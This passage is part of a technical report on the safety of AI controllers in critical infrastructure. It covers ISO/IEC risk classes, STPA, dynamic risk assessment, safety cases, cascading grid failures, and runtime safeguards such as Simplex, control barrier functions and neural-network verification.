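AI technology falls into one of three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. When ISO and IEC published the report, they knew of no adequate methods for Class III at any usage level from A1 to C. They expect most deep-learning models to fall into Class II or III.

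Under this scheme, the AI controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili would be at level C, because separate safety systems back them up but the AI affects how often those systems have to act. The scheme allows a model to keep learning in operation only at level D, so it would not allow a controller that experiments on live equipment, like the one Google and Trane tested in two buildings, if the controller's actions could affect a safety function.

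ISO and IEC suggest that one way to avoid the testing problem is to redesign the system so that safety no longer depends directly on the AI, which moves the AI from level A to level C. Engineers then need to prove that the safety instrumented system works, and they can do this with conventional methods. For the AI, they mainly need to know how often it causes upsets, which they can learn from a plant's own records within a few years. They still have to find out whether those upsets are the kind that also overwhelm the operator or the safety system.

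TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains advice and no binding requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a technical specification in several parts. ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a new project in May 2024. It will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 3 will give examples of application. It was still a committee draft in April 2026, and the period for national bodies to comment on it closed on 11 April.

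### STPA: accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees are best at finding accidents that start with a broken component. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) for accidents that can happen while every component works as designed. A team first decides which losses and hazards it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the team asks when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or too late.

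One of the AI's control actions at the reactor is to reduce the cooling flow. This is unsafe if unreacted material is building up in the vessel, because the material may later react all at once and release more heat than the cooling can remove.

The team then looks for ways this could happen. Suppose an operator adds an extra ingredient by hand. The ingredient is cold, so the temperature falls. The AI receives the temperature but no signal that an ingredient was added. In its training data, a falling temperature meant that the reaction was slowing down, so it reduces the cooling to save energy. A few minutes later the ingredient starts to react. The sensor was accurate, the valve moved correctly, the operator followed the recipe and the AI did what it had learned to do.

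The team therefore sets a safety constraint that the AI must not reduce cooling until the added material has reacted. Engineers could give the AI a signal from the ingredient valve and retrain it, but they would then have to show that it had learned the right response. A conventional rule that keeps cooling above a fixed minimum after each addition is easier to verify.

STPA produces no probabilities, so the owner cannot use it to estimate whether this accident is likely to happen once in ten years or once in 10,000. Its results also depend on which scenarios the team thinks of. But it can add scenarios to the fault tree that a search for broken parts would probably have missed.

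### Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment

An ordinary event tree has a fixed order of events and usually one failure probability for each protection. *Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment* links the tree to a simulation of the plant, so the timing of events and the probability of failure can depend on what has happened so far.

A good AI controller can hide a developing problem and so leave the operator less time to respond. Suppose the reactor's cooling pump slowly loses power. Under manual control, the temperature rises by 2°C a minute. The alarm sounds at 90°C and the safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down at 110°C, so the operator has ten minutes to respond. Under AI control, the controller keeps the temperature steady by gradually opening the cooling valve. By the time the valve is fully open, the pump is much weaker and the temperature climbs by 6°C a minute, which gives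 the operator just over three minutes between the alarm and the shutdown.

A dynamic analysis would simulate this thousands of times with different pump faults, operator response times and equipment failures, and count how many runs end in an accident. The operator's failure probability would then depend on the time available instead of being fixed at 0.1. The analysis might also show that an earlier alarm, based on the valve's position, would help more than a better AI model.

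Dynamic analysis requires a large amount of computing and many more assumptions than a simple event tree. Its results depend on an accurate plant simulation and realistic data about how quickly people respond. If either is poor, the analysis can be less reliable than an event tree with cautious estimates.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulations require one for offshore oil and gas installations. For the reactor, the main claim might be that the plant will have no more than 0.0005 accidents a year with the AI in use. Several narrower claims would have to support it:

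- The AI cannot change or disable the safety instrumented system. Wiring diagrams and tests would support this.
- The plant has no more than 0.5 upsets a year. The evidence would be operating records since the last change to the model.
- Operators respond in time even when the AI has been hiding a fault, as shown by drills in a simulator.
- The AI hands over to a fallback controller when conditions move outside those in which engineers tested it.

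This lets engineers include evidence that can't be multiplied as a number, such as how they chose the training data or what they found using STPA. Reviewers can also see where the evidence is weak. If the only evidence for the claim about operators is a drill held on a quiet afternoon, they can ask for a harder drill.

The main danger is that people write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. People could make the same assumption about an AI controller that has run without trouble for years, especially if those years included no serious emergency.

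### Applications to infrastructure in 2026

Two publications from 2026 apply this kind of thinking to infrastructure, but neither calculates a risk. Sharma and Pursiainen draw on TR 5469 and related ISO work on controllability, and conclude that greater autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take over in time. They choose an oversight mode by judging factors such as the complexity of the task and the severity of the consequences. An owner could use their scheme to decide which actions need human approval, but not to check whether the plant meets a limit such as 0.0005 accidents a year.

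The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance on AI for infrastructure operators that covers testing, predictable behaviour and safe failure. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* and asked companies to contribute examples and identify gaps in existing guidance. One of their own examples is a plant-monitoring system that checks whether it is still operating under the conditions in which engineers verified it. They do not yet explain how an operator should quantify the remaining risk.

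The published figures on the controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili are not enough to fill in an event tree for either plant. An outside engineer would also need to know how many upsets occurred under AI control, how often operators or safety systems had to step in, and which sensors the AI shares with those operators and systems.

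## How does one failure spread to other systems?

On a power grid, one failure can put more strain on the remaining equipment and cause further failures. Outage records show that most failures don't spread, but those that do become more likely to keep spreading with each step. AI could make these chains of failures larger if AI controllers make big changes that others cannot correct, or if many operators rely on the same model. The evidence for these effects of AI comes from simulations and theory, not from real blackouts.

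### The branching model

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, treat a blackout as a family tree in which each failure may have children, the failures that follow it. An undamaged line that its protection has switched off also counts as a failure, because it can't carry power.

Suppose each failure leads to *r* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to *r* failures in the next stage, *r*² in the stage after that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total is:

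1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The total is 2 failures when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8, and 10 when it is 0.9. A small increase in *r* therefore adds many more failures when *r* is already high. If a storm takes out three lines at once, each of these totals triples.

Individual cascades differ widely from the average. In Dobson and his co-authors' version of the model, about 41% of initial failures cause no others even when *r* is 0.9, while a few cause dozens.

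At *r* = 1, very large cascades become a major part of the risk. A cascade of 1,000 failures is only about 32 times less likely than one of 100. If it does ten times as much damage, it contributes about a third as much to the total risk. When *r* is above 1, a cascade may still die out by chance, but it can also grow until no equipment is left to fail or something else stops it.

Dobson and colleagues expect *r* to rise with the load on the grid, because heavily loaded lines have less room for extra power. They suggest that operators keep *r* below a chosen maximum, which would mean limiting how much power the grid carries and accepting the cost. An AI controller that saves money by running lines closer to their limits could therefore make cascades larger even if it makes no errors.

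### Estimating *r* from outage records

Utilities record the minute at which each line goes out of service. Researchers treat outages more than an hour apart as separate cascades, because operators have usually finished responding by then. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new stage, because automatic protection usually acts faster than that. Researchers count the outages in each stage as parents of the outages in the next, and divide the number of children by the number of parents.

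*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) applied this method to 8,864 outages at a North American utility. Of these, 6,254 were initial outages and the other 2,610 followed them. Every outage counts as a possible parent, so *r* is 2,610 / 8,864, or 0.29.

That average combines rates that rise sharply as a cascade proceeds. Each initial outage led to an average of 0.18 outages in the next stage, and each of those led to 0.38 more. The rate then rose to 0.52 and 0.68, and levelled off at roughly 0.75. At 0.75, each new outage leads to an average of three more in total over the later stages, so an operator who relied on the overall average would badly underestimate a cascade already under way. Dobson and Carreras calculated that reducing the spread at an early stage prevents more large cascades than reducing it later.

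Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found a similar pattern in 14 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the north-western United States. His fitted formula implies that a cascade has a 17% chance of going beyond its first stage. If it does, it has a 38% chance of going beyond the second, and then a 52% chance of going beyond the third. Only 0.5% of cascades reach ten stages, compared with 3.7% of those during storms.

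*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) estimated *r* from the same records at 0.55 for cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 for the rest. Some of that difference comes from the method. The average line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times a year otherwise, so a storm can bring down two unconnected lines within an hour, and the method will count the second as a child of the first. A cascade also counted as weather-related if any of its outages had a weather cause, which is more likely in a long cascade.

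Weather may also explain part of the rise from stage to stage. Cascades that reach a fifth stage are more likely to have happened in a storm, when *r* was high from the start.

The model leaves out several things that matter in an emergency:

- **Cause.** Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, stress that a parent need not have caused its children. The model only reproduces how many failures tend to follow.
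- **Location.** It predicts how many lines will fail, but not which ones. A map of the grid may not help much either: *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (2015) reports that outages spread along a network of influences that differs from the grid's physical layout.
- **What stops a cascade.** The 2003 blackout in North America disconnected several hundred high-voltage lines but did not black out the whole interconnected grid. Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006), in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*, suggest that cutting off some customers, or splitting the grid into separate islands, can relieve the strain. The basic model includes neither.

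The Bonneville records start in 1999 and predate the AI controllers described earlier. They show how failures spread through a conventional grid, but not yet whether AI raises or lowers *r*.

### Power, water and communications

Water utilities need electricity for their pumps, and many power plants need water for cooling. Both need communications to read distant sensors and operate equipment remotely, and communications equipment needs electricity. A failure in one sector can therefore spread to another and then cause further failures in the first.

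In an invented example of the branching model, each power failure causes on average 0.6 further power failures and 0.3 water failures, and each water failure causes 0.5 further water failures and 0.4 power failures. A grid operator who counts only power failures finds that *r* is 0.6 and expects a total of 2.5 failures. But each failure of either kind causes an average of 0.9 others, so the expected total is 10. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applied the same idea within a power grid. It counted other kinds of loss along with line outages and found that the grid was closer to the critical point than line outages alone suggested.

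*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known formal model of interdependent networks. The model has two networks, such as one of power stations and one of communication centres, and each station is paired with one centre. A station or centre works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

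Suppose a disaster leaves a fraction *p* of the power stations intact. Some of the others lose their connection to the main cluster and fail, which disables their communication centres. That breaks up the communication network, more centres fail, and they disable more power stations. If each network has random links, with an average of *k* per station or centre, the fraction *P* still working at the end satisfies:

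*P* = *p* (1 − e^(−*kP*))²

The term in brackets is the chance of having at least one link to the working cluster. It is squared because both partners need such a link.

A single network with four links per node keeps a main cluster until the disaster has destroyed 75% of it. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse completely once the disaster has destroyed about 39% of one of them. At that point, the working share of each network drops suddenly from about 31% to zero. An operator who watched the networks shrink gradually might not realise how close they were to collapse.

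Real infrastructure is less fragile than the model. Hospitals and pumping stations often have backup generators, and the water tank in the earlier example would last eight hours without its pumps. The model leaves out such delays and assumes that every station depends completely on its partner. It treats any part cut off from the main cluster as failed, although part of a grid can sometimes run alone. It also ignores how much power flows along each line, so it can miss overloads that spread without breaking the network apart. The model is useful for showing that dependence can make a collapse abrupt, but its 39% is not an estimate for any real city.

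### When more operators use AI

RAND, a US research organisation, has simulated what happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing model in which generators decide how much power to produce and load aggregators decide how much to take for their customers.

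At each step, the program picks one operator at random and lets it change its amount, unless a simulated communications fault has cut it off. Operators usually choose an option with a high payoff, but occasionally they choose a bad one. Everyone receives a penalty if production and consumption don't match. AI lets an operator consider every possible amount instead of only those close to its current one.

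Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each type. For each case, they ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps and tracked a score for the whole grid that combined the benefits of using electricity, the cost of producing it and the penalty for imbalance. The best possible score was close to zero.

With one AI operator of each type, the grid's score improved slowly and ended at an average of about −15,000. With three of each type, it reached a similar score much faster and stayed fairly stable. With six or more, it improved faster still, but some runs then fell towards a much worse state, with a score of about −4.5 million. In the original version of the model, runs that had settled in that state never recovered. More runs fell as more operators used AI, but the paper shows this only in graphs, without counts.

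The AI operators' occasional bad choices did more damage because these operators could make bigger changes, not because they were worse at choosing. The next operator often couldn't make up for the damage. Operators without AI could make only small mistakes, which others could correct.

Tapia and colleagues tested three other advantages of AI: faster decisions, more reliable communications and a higher chance of picking the best option. None of these caused the same decline. When they restricted AI operators to small changes at each step and kept the other advantages, the grid was stable, but its score settled at about −970,000, well short of the best.

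These simulations have no power lines that can overload and no cascading failures, and their scores don't correspond to numbers of customers without electricity. RAND's summary for general readers therefore overstates their realism when it describes them as simulations of "a working power grid". The paper also suggests that operators without AI helped to steady the grid, whereas the summary says they struggled to respond to the other operators' unexpected moves.

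The model represents AI only as a longer list of options. When Tapia and colleagues first ran the original model, which gives every operator the full list and does not include AI, many runs fell into the same bad state. They could not fully reproduce its creators' results, and the working paper has not been through formal peer review. The simulations are a reason to study large, uncoordinated changes on real grids, but they don't show how many AI operators a grid can safely have.

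### Weak points in an AI-run microgrid

A microgrid is a small local grid, for example on a hospital campus, that can disconnect from the main grid and run on its own generators, solar panels and batteries. This can protect its customers from a wider blackout. In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) looked for structural weaknesses in published proposals for AI in microgrids. These weaknesses exist even without a storm or attack.

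The first question is whether the parts of the system can affect each other in unexpected ways. Suppose an AI forecast of a sunny afternoon leads a hospital's energy-management software to run the battery down in the morning. If clouds arrive and the main grid fails, the hospital has neither solar power nor a charged battery, even though the software followed the forecast correctly.

A microgrid has little room to correct a mistake because it lacks the large spinning generators and other buffers of a main grid. Gazos and colleagues think AI could help, since a better forecast gives controllers more time to react, but the microgrid would then depend more heavily on the forecast.

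A central controller can coordinate the whole microgrid but may miss local detail, while local controllers respond quickly but can't measure the overall effect of their actions. Gazos and colleagues favour combining the two, with local controllers detecting hazards and a central one coordinating the response.

A microgrid's owner may also add batteries or solar panels, and the AI model then needs retraining. Retraining can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses what it learned earlier. A controller retrained on data from the new batteries might handle them well but respond worse to a rare fault it used to manage.

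Finally, Gazos and colleagues argue that, unlike a human operator, an AI controller cannot improvise a truly new action and has to pass control to people when conditions go beyond its training. In the arrangement they describe, the former operators help to design and train the system but no longer run it day to day. The people with the most useful knowledge may therefore not be on duty when the AI hands over control.

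The study covers papers published up to July 2022, most of which described simulations or experiments. It can help engineers decide what to check in a new design, but it gives no failure rates.

### The same model in many control rooms

Suppose hundreds of microgrids use the same AI model, and it misclassifies an unusual but harmless voltage dip as a serious fault. They might all disconnect from the main grid at once, taking their spare generation with them. Losing one microgrid would hardly affect the main grid, but losing hundreds could cause the kind of emergency that disconnecting is meant to protect against.

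This is a common-cause failure, like the jammed sensor at the reactor, but spread across many companies. Suppose ten grid operators each use an AI controller that fails in 5% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, at least one controller fails in about 40% of emergencies, but the chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model and every failure comes from misleading data that they all receive, all ten fail together in 5% of emergencies and none fails in the other 95%.

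The average number of failures is the same in both cases. But a regulator who counted emergencies with at least one failure would see far fewer with the shared model, and might conclude that it was safer.

Simultaneous failures are worse because operators rely on their neighbours. If a shared forecasting model underestimates demand in a severe cold spell, each operator may schedule too little generation and plan to import the rest from neighbours who have made the same mistake. In the branching model with *r* = 0.8, ten failures at once lead to an expected total of 50. The real figure could be higher, because *r* is likely to rise when many systems have already failed.

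In the Bonneville records, Dobson and colleagues found that when several lines failed at the start of a cascade, further outages followed in 25% of cases if the lines were in separate parts of the network, compared with 16% if they were connected. A faulty shared model could cause scattered failures of this kind, although storms probably explain some of the difference.

The risk that systems at different companies will fail together depends on what they share. Yokogawa's controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili use the same learning algorithm but control different processes, so an error that one learned from its plant's data would not necessarily appear in the other. But even models from different vendors can fail together if they rely on the same weather forecast or cloud service.

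In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The fault wasn't in an AI controller, but a bad update to a widely used controller could spread in the same way, as could an attack through its supplier. Operators can reduce the risk by staggering updates and keeping a fallback controller that doesn't depend on the same supplier. To judge the remaining risk, they also need to know which neighbouring operators use the same model.

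## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits?

Engineers can check a learned controller's actions while it runs, using the Simplex architecture, control barrier functions or predictive safety filters, and replace any action that could break a safety limit. They can also use formal verification to prove that a neural network has certain properties before installing it. These techniques can give mathematical guarantees, which testing alone can't. But the guarantees depend on a model of the equipment and the demand on it, and an emergency can make that model wrong.

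### A tank that must not run low

A water tank with a floor area of 100 square metres must stay at least 2 m full to keep up the pressure in the pipes. Customers draw 0.2 cubic metres a second, so the level falls by 2 mm a second when the pump is off. The pump takes 120 seconds to start, and the level falls another 24 cm in that time. The latest safe moment to start the pump is therefore when the level reaches:

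2 + (120 × 0.2) / 100 = 2.24 m

An AI controller runs the pump when electricity is cheap, and sometimes lets the tank run low just before the price drops. If the AI hasn't started the pump by the time the water level falls to 2.24 m, the safeguard has to start it. This assumes that the running pump delivers at least as much water as customers use.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues designed Simplex so that engineers could use a complex controller without proving that it is safe. A decision module switches control between the complex controller and a simple fallback. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. If the water in a tank must stay above 2 m, a level of 2.1 m with the pump off is within the limit but not recoverable, because the level will drop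 below 2 m before the pump delivers any water.

At each check:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as leaving the pump off.
2. The decision module calculates where that action could take the tank before the next check.
3. If the tank would still be recoverable, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over and starts the pump.

With a check every 10 seconds, the level can fall 2 cm between checks, so the module has to switch at 2.26 m.

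The fallback can be much cruder than the AI. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding ground collisions whose fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. But the fallback has to work without a person, so engineers at Yokkaichi, where operators set the valves by hand when the AI is off, would first have to build an automatic one.

If a system starts in a recoverable state, Simplex guarantees that it stays within its limits whatever the AI proposes, provided engineers have identified the recoverable states correctly. The fallback and the decision module must also run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If they share a computer with the AI and that computer crashes, they cannot start the pump.

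Engineers normally have to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so engineers can use more capable fallbacks that are hard to verify.

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the AI and to retrain it after a failure. Switching back too early can make the two controllers alternate rapidly, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time before the AI can resume.

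### Control barrier functions

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and corrects individual actions. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, written *h*, which measures the safety margin. It is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. Every action must satisfy:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*c* × *h*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *c* is a positive number that engineers choose. The margin may shrink no faster than *c* times its current value, so at zero it may not shrink at all. If the inequality always holds, the margin after *t* seconds is at least *h*(0) × e^(−*ct*), which never drops below zero.

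At each step, the filter calculates which permitted action is closest to the AI's proposal. If the proposal satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) uses this method to protect inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. In that paper, the margin is the square of the maximum current minus the square of the actual current.

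When the tank's pump is off, the margin is the level minus 2.24 m, because it has to allow for the water customers will use while the pump starts. Subtracting only 2 m would be too little, since at 2 m with the pump off, no action can stop the level from falling for the next two minutes.

A smaller *c* makes the filter act earlier. The margin *h* shrinks by 0.002 m a second while the pump is off, so the inequality allows the pump to stay off only while *h* is at least 0.002/*c*. The filter starts the pump at 2.26 m if *c* is 0.1 per second, and at 2.44 m if *c* is 0.01 per second.

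According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the guarantee requires accurate and recent measurements, equipment powerful enough to make the correction, and a fallback in case the calculation fails. *Physical AI* also warns that a proof for continuous control may not hold when the filter acts at intervals or after a delay. If the tank's level reading is a minute old, the true level could be 12 cm lower.

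Finding a valid barrier function is hard for a large system with many interacting limits. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, construct one from a set of states that engineers have shown to be safe. Their method requires a linear model, in which effects are proportional to their causes. Such a model only approximates a grid under severe stress.

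### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks whether a safe plan would still exist after the AI's next action. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan covering a fixed number of steps. The plan must start as close as possible to the AI's action, stay within every limit and end in a region that engineers have already proved safe.
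3. If the filter finds a plan, it carries out the first step and then plans again.
4. If it finds none, it looks for a shorter plan that ends when the last successful one would have ended.
5. Once that time has passed, a simple controller takes over and keeps the system in the safe region.

Suppose the tank's filter plans in 10-second steps and the AI proposes leaving the pump off. The filter tests a plan that leaves the pump off for one step and then starts it. The level would drop by 26 cm before the pumped water arrived, so the filter accepts the AI's action as long as the level is at least 2.26 m. Unlike a fixed threshold, the plan can account for a forecast, such as higher demand from seven in the morning.

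If the model is right and a safe plan exists at the start, one will exist at every later step. But Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor errors in the model can make the filter fail. They add a second calculation with slightly relaxed limits. This calculation always has a solution, which steers the system back to where the original filter works.

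Planning at every step takes more computing than checking a barrier function. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, uses a simpler check that quickly simulates each proposed grid action and blocks unsafe ones.

### Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification examines the neural network itself. An engineer might want proof that the tank's network starts the pump at every level below 2.26 m, whatever the electricity price. Such a proof would cover every combination of level and price within a stated range, while tests can cover only some of them.

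Many neural networks consist of units, or neurons, that either pass on a positive number or output zero. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, represented each neuron's two modes as a yes-or-no variable and used an optimisation program to find the inputs that a network would classify as safe or unsafe. They tested the method on model grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. But the number of possible combinations of modes doubles with each neuron, and 100 neurons have more than 10³⁰.

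In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used a faster method that calculates upper and lower bounds on the neural network's output. If both bounds are within the safe limits, no input in the range being checked can push the output past those limits. Otherwise, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. The team also used the bounds in training to penalise networks with bad worst cases.

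Researchers have built neural networks that choose the cheapest power plant settings that meet demand, using model grids of 57 to 793 buses. One type of network, which predicts the voltage at every bus, was up to 60,000 times faster than a conventional program. On the 57-bus grid, the researchers proved that no input in the range they considered would make this network overload a line.

The results for the 793-bus grid were much weaker. The new training method reduced the upper bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. That is still far outside the usual limits, and Giraud and colleagues say it may need to come down further before widespread use. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05 times the nominal voltage, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. They call a constraint verified when they have proven an upper bound on how badly the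 network could break it, so the network may still break a verified constraint.

The proofs' main weakness in an emergency is their limited range. They cover demand between 60% and 100% of nominal on a grid whose layout doesn't change, so a cold spell that pushes demand to 110%, or a storm that takes out a line, puts the grid outside that range. Narrowing the range almost eliminated the violations for another type of network, but an emergency controller needs a wider one.

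### Tests on real and realistic equipment

Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch tested their barrier-function filter on a real electric motor. They calculated the solutions in advance, so during operation the filter only had to find which of 127 regions the motor was in and apply a simple formula. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes one on a real F-16 fighter jet, which, like the motor, is much smaller than a power grid.

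The closest equivalent for a whole grid is a simulation. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) applied a filter to the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard ten-generator model of the New England grid.

| Study | System | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Wabersich and colleagues | Real motor, two state variables | At most 0.028 milliseconds (ms), within a control cycle of 0.15 ms |
| Wabersich and colleagues | Simulated chain of pendulums, ten state variables | 3.4 ms on average, within a cycle of 100 ms |
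| Albustami and colleagues | Simulated 39-bus grid, severe voltage test | 15.4 ms on average and 86.9 ms at worst, with 20 ms available |
| Giraud and colleagues | Neural networks for grids of 57 to 793 buses | Verification before use, with time limits of 100 seconds (57 and 118 buses) or 300 seconds (300 and 793 buses) |

On the 39-bus grid, the average step finished within the available time, but the slowest steps came while voltages were changing in complicated ways, when a late correction could do the most harm. Many real transmission grids have thousands of buses, but when Albustami and colleagues tried a grid with 140, the program could not set up the equations in a practical time.

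One way around this is to give each inverter its own small filter. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tested this in a detailed simulation of a modified 39-bus grid. The filters kept the frequency within the safe range, whereas without them it fell below the limit at several inverters. But *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) points out that such filters rely on estimates of frequency and its rate of change, and that designers still have to account for delays and errors in those estimates.

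Research on water systems is also at the simulation stage. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, includes a simulated system of four connected tanks.

### When the emergency changes the model

Suppose firefighters connect their hoses and demand on the tank doubles to 0.4 cubic metres a second. The filter's model still uses a demand of 0.2, so the filter starts the pump at 2.24 m as before. The level now falls by 4 mm a second, so it drops 48 cm to 1.76 m in the 120 seconds before water arrives.

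The filter failed because its proof assumed a demand of 0.2, and the fire changed the demand. The sensor, the pump and the filter's software all worked as designed, and the proof contained no mistake. Simplex and a predictive filter would fail in the same way if they used the old demand figure. A filter on a power grid would have the same problem if its model still included a line that a storm had brought down.

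### When no safe action exists

Suppose the tank's pump can deliver only 0.3 cubic metres a second. During the fire, the level keeps falling by 6 cm a minute even with the pump at full output, and no pump setting satisfies the barrier inequality.

A strict filter has no answer in this situation. Many filters therefore allow a violation but penalise it. The filter of Albustami and colleagues chooses the action that minimises:

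(change to the proposed action)² + *κ* × (size of the violation)²

The large number *κ* puts a heavy penalty on violations, so the filter allows one only when avoiding it is impossible or would take an extreme change. If there are several limits, the program adds up their squared violations.

In one test by Albustami and colleagues, demand on the 39-bus grid rose by 20% in two seconds. Without the filter, the simulated grid collapsed after 2.6 seconds. With it, the grid was still running when the test ended at 3.8 seconds, although voltage deviated from nominal by up to about 9%, exceeding the 5% limit. They describe this as preventing collapse, not as keeping the grid safe. Their formal proofs require that a safe action always exists, so they cover only mild disturbances, such as a 2% rise in demand.

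That filter could adjust only the generators. In a real emergency, the best option may be to disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest, and a filter can do this only if engineers have given it control of the switches. In the earlier example, where a city lost one of its three supply lines, the remaining two carried 100 MW too much between them. If disconnection is available at a high penalty, the filter can cut off 100 MW of demand after it has used up the options with lower penalties.

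The form of the penalty also affects which outcome the filter selects. If violations are squared, two lines that are each 50 MW over their limits incur a penalty of 5,000, while one line that is 100 MW over incurs 10,000. The filter therefore selects the first outcome, even though relays might then disconnect both lines.

Closing a valve to customers who use 0.1 cubic metres a second would stop the tank's level from falling. Someone has to decide beforehand which streets lose water and that the fire hoses and the hospital stay connected, because the filter only applies those priorities.

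### Three remedies

Engineers can set a wider margin. If they design for a demand of 0.4, the pump starts at 2.48 m and the tank stays above 2 m during the fire. However, the AI can then use less of the tank to avoid expensive electricity. The margin also fails if the emergency is worse than planned. If a burst main raises demand to 0.6 during the fire, the level again falls to 1.76 m.

Safety margins have drawbacks on power grids too. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), many grid operators, including some in the United States, Britain and Australia, are considering safety filters for renewable generators and other small power sources. But nobody yet knows how much the filters would limit these sources' ability to help keep the grid's frequency stable.

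**Online re-estimation.** The filter can also measure how fast the level is falling and update its estimate of demand. If the fire starts when the tank is at 3 m, the filter has over two minutes to adjust before the level reaches 2.48 m. If the fire starts at 2.3 m, re-estimation comes too late, because the level would fall to 1.82 m even if the filter started the pump immediately.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tests a filter of this kind for cruise control in cars. The filter adjusts its margin according to the errors in its recent predictions. Each step took about 2 ms on average on the researchers' computer, so computing time need not be the obstacle. However, the filter can respond to a change only after the change affects those errors. A faulty level sensor would corrupt both the measurement and the estimate.

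Suppose an **independent safety instrumented system** has its own float switch, which opens a valve from a neighbouring reservoir when the level drops to 2.06 m, and water arrives within 10 seconds. With demand at 0.4, the level falls another 4 cm, to 2.02 m. With demand at 0.6, it stops at 2 m, as long as the valve can supply water at that rate.

Engineers still had to assume a maximum demand when they chose 2.06 m. But an error in the assumed demand matters much less, because the level has only 10 seconds to fall instead of 120. The switch is also simple enough that engineers can test it and assign it a safety integrity level.

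This protection has to be separate from the AI's equipment, with no network connection through which the AI could change the trip level or switch the protection off. The water company also has to keep a reserve in the neighbouring reservoir that the AI cannot use. Otherwise, if the same AI manages both reservoirs and has let both run low before the same hour of cheap electricity, the valve will open but deliver too little water.

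## How do AI controllers perform in simulated emergencies?

In simulations, learned controllers keep a power grid running much longer than it would last with no action. But they often fail on larger grids, and a simple search for the best next action sometimes does about as well as they do. Language-model agents can carry out engineering studies and recover a small simulated plant from known faults, but their success varies with the model and the fault. Few of these tests separate unfamiliar faults from severe ones, although that difference matters most in a real emergency.

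### Emergency load shedding

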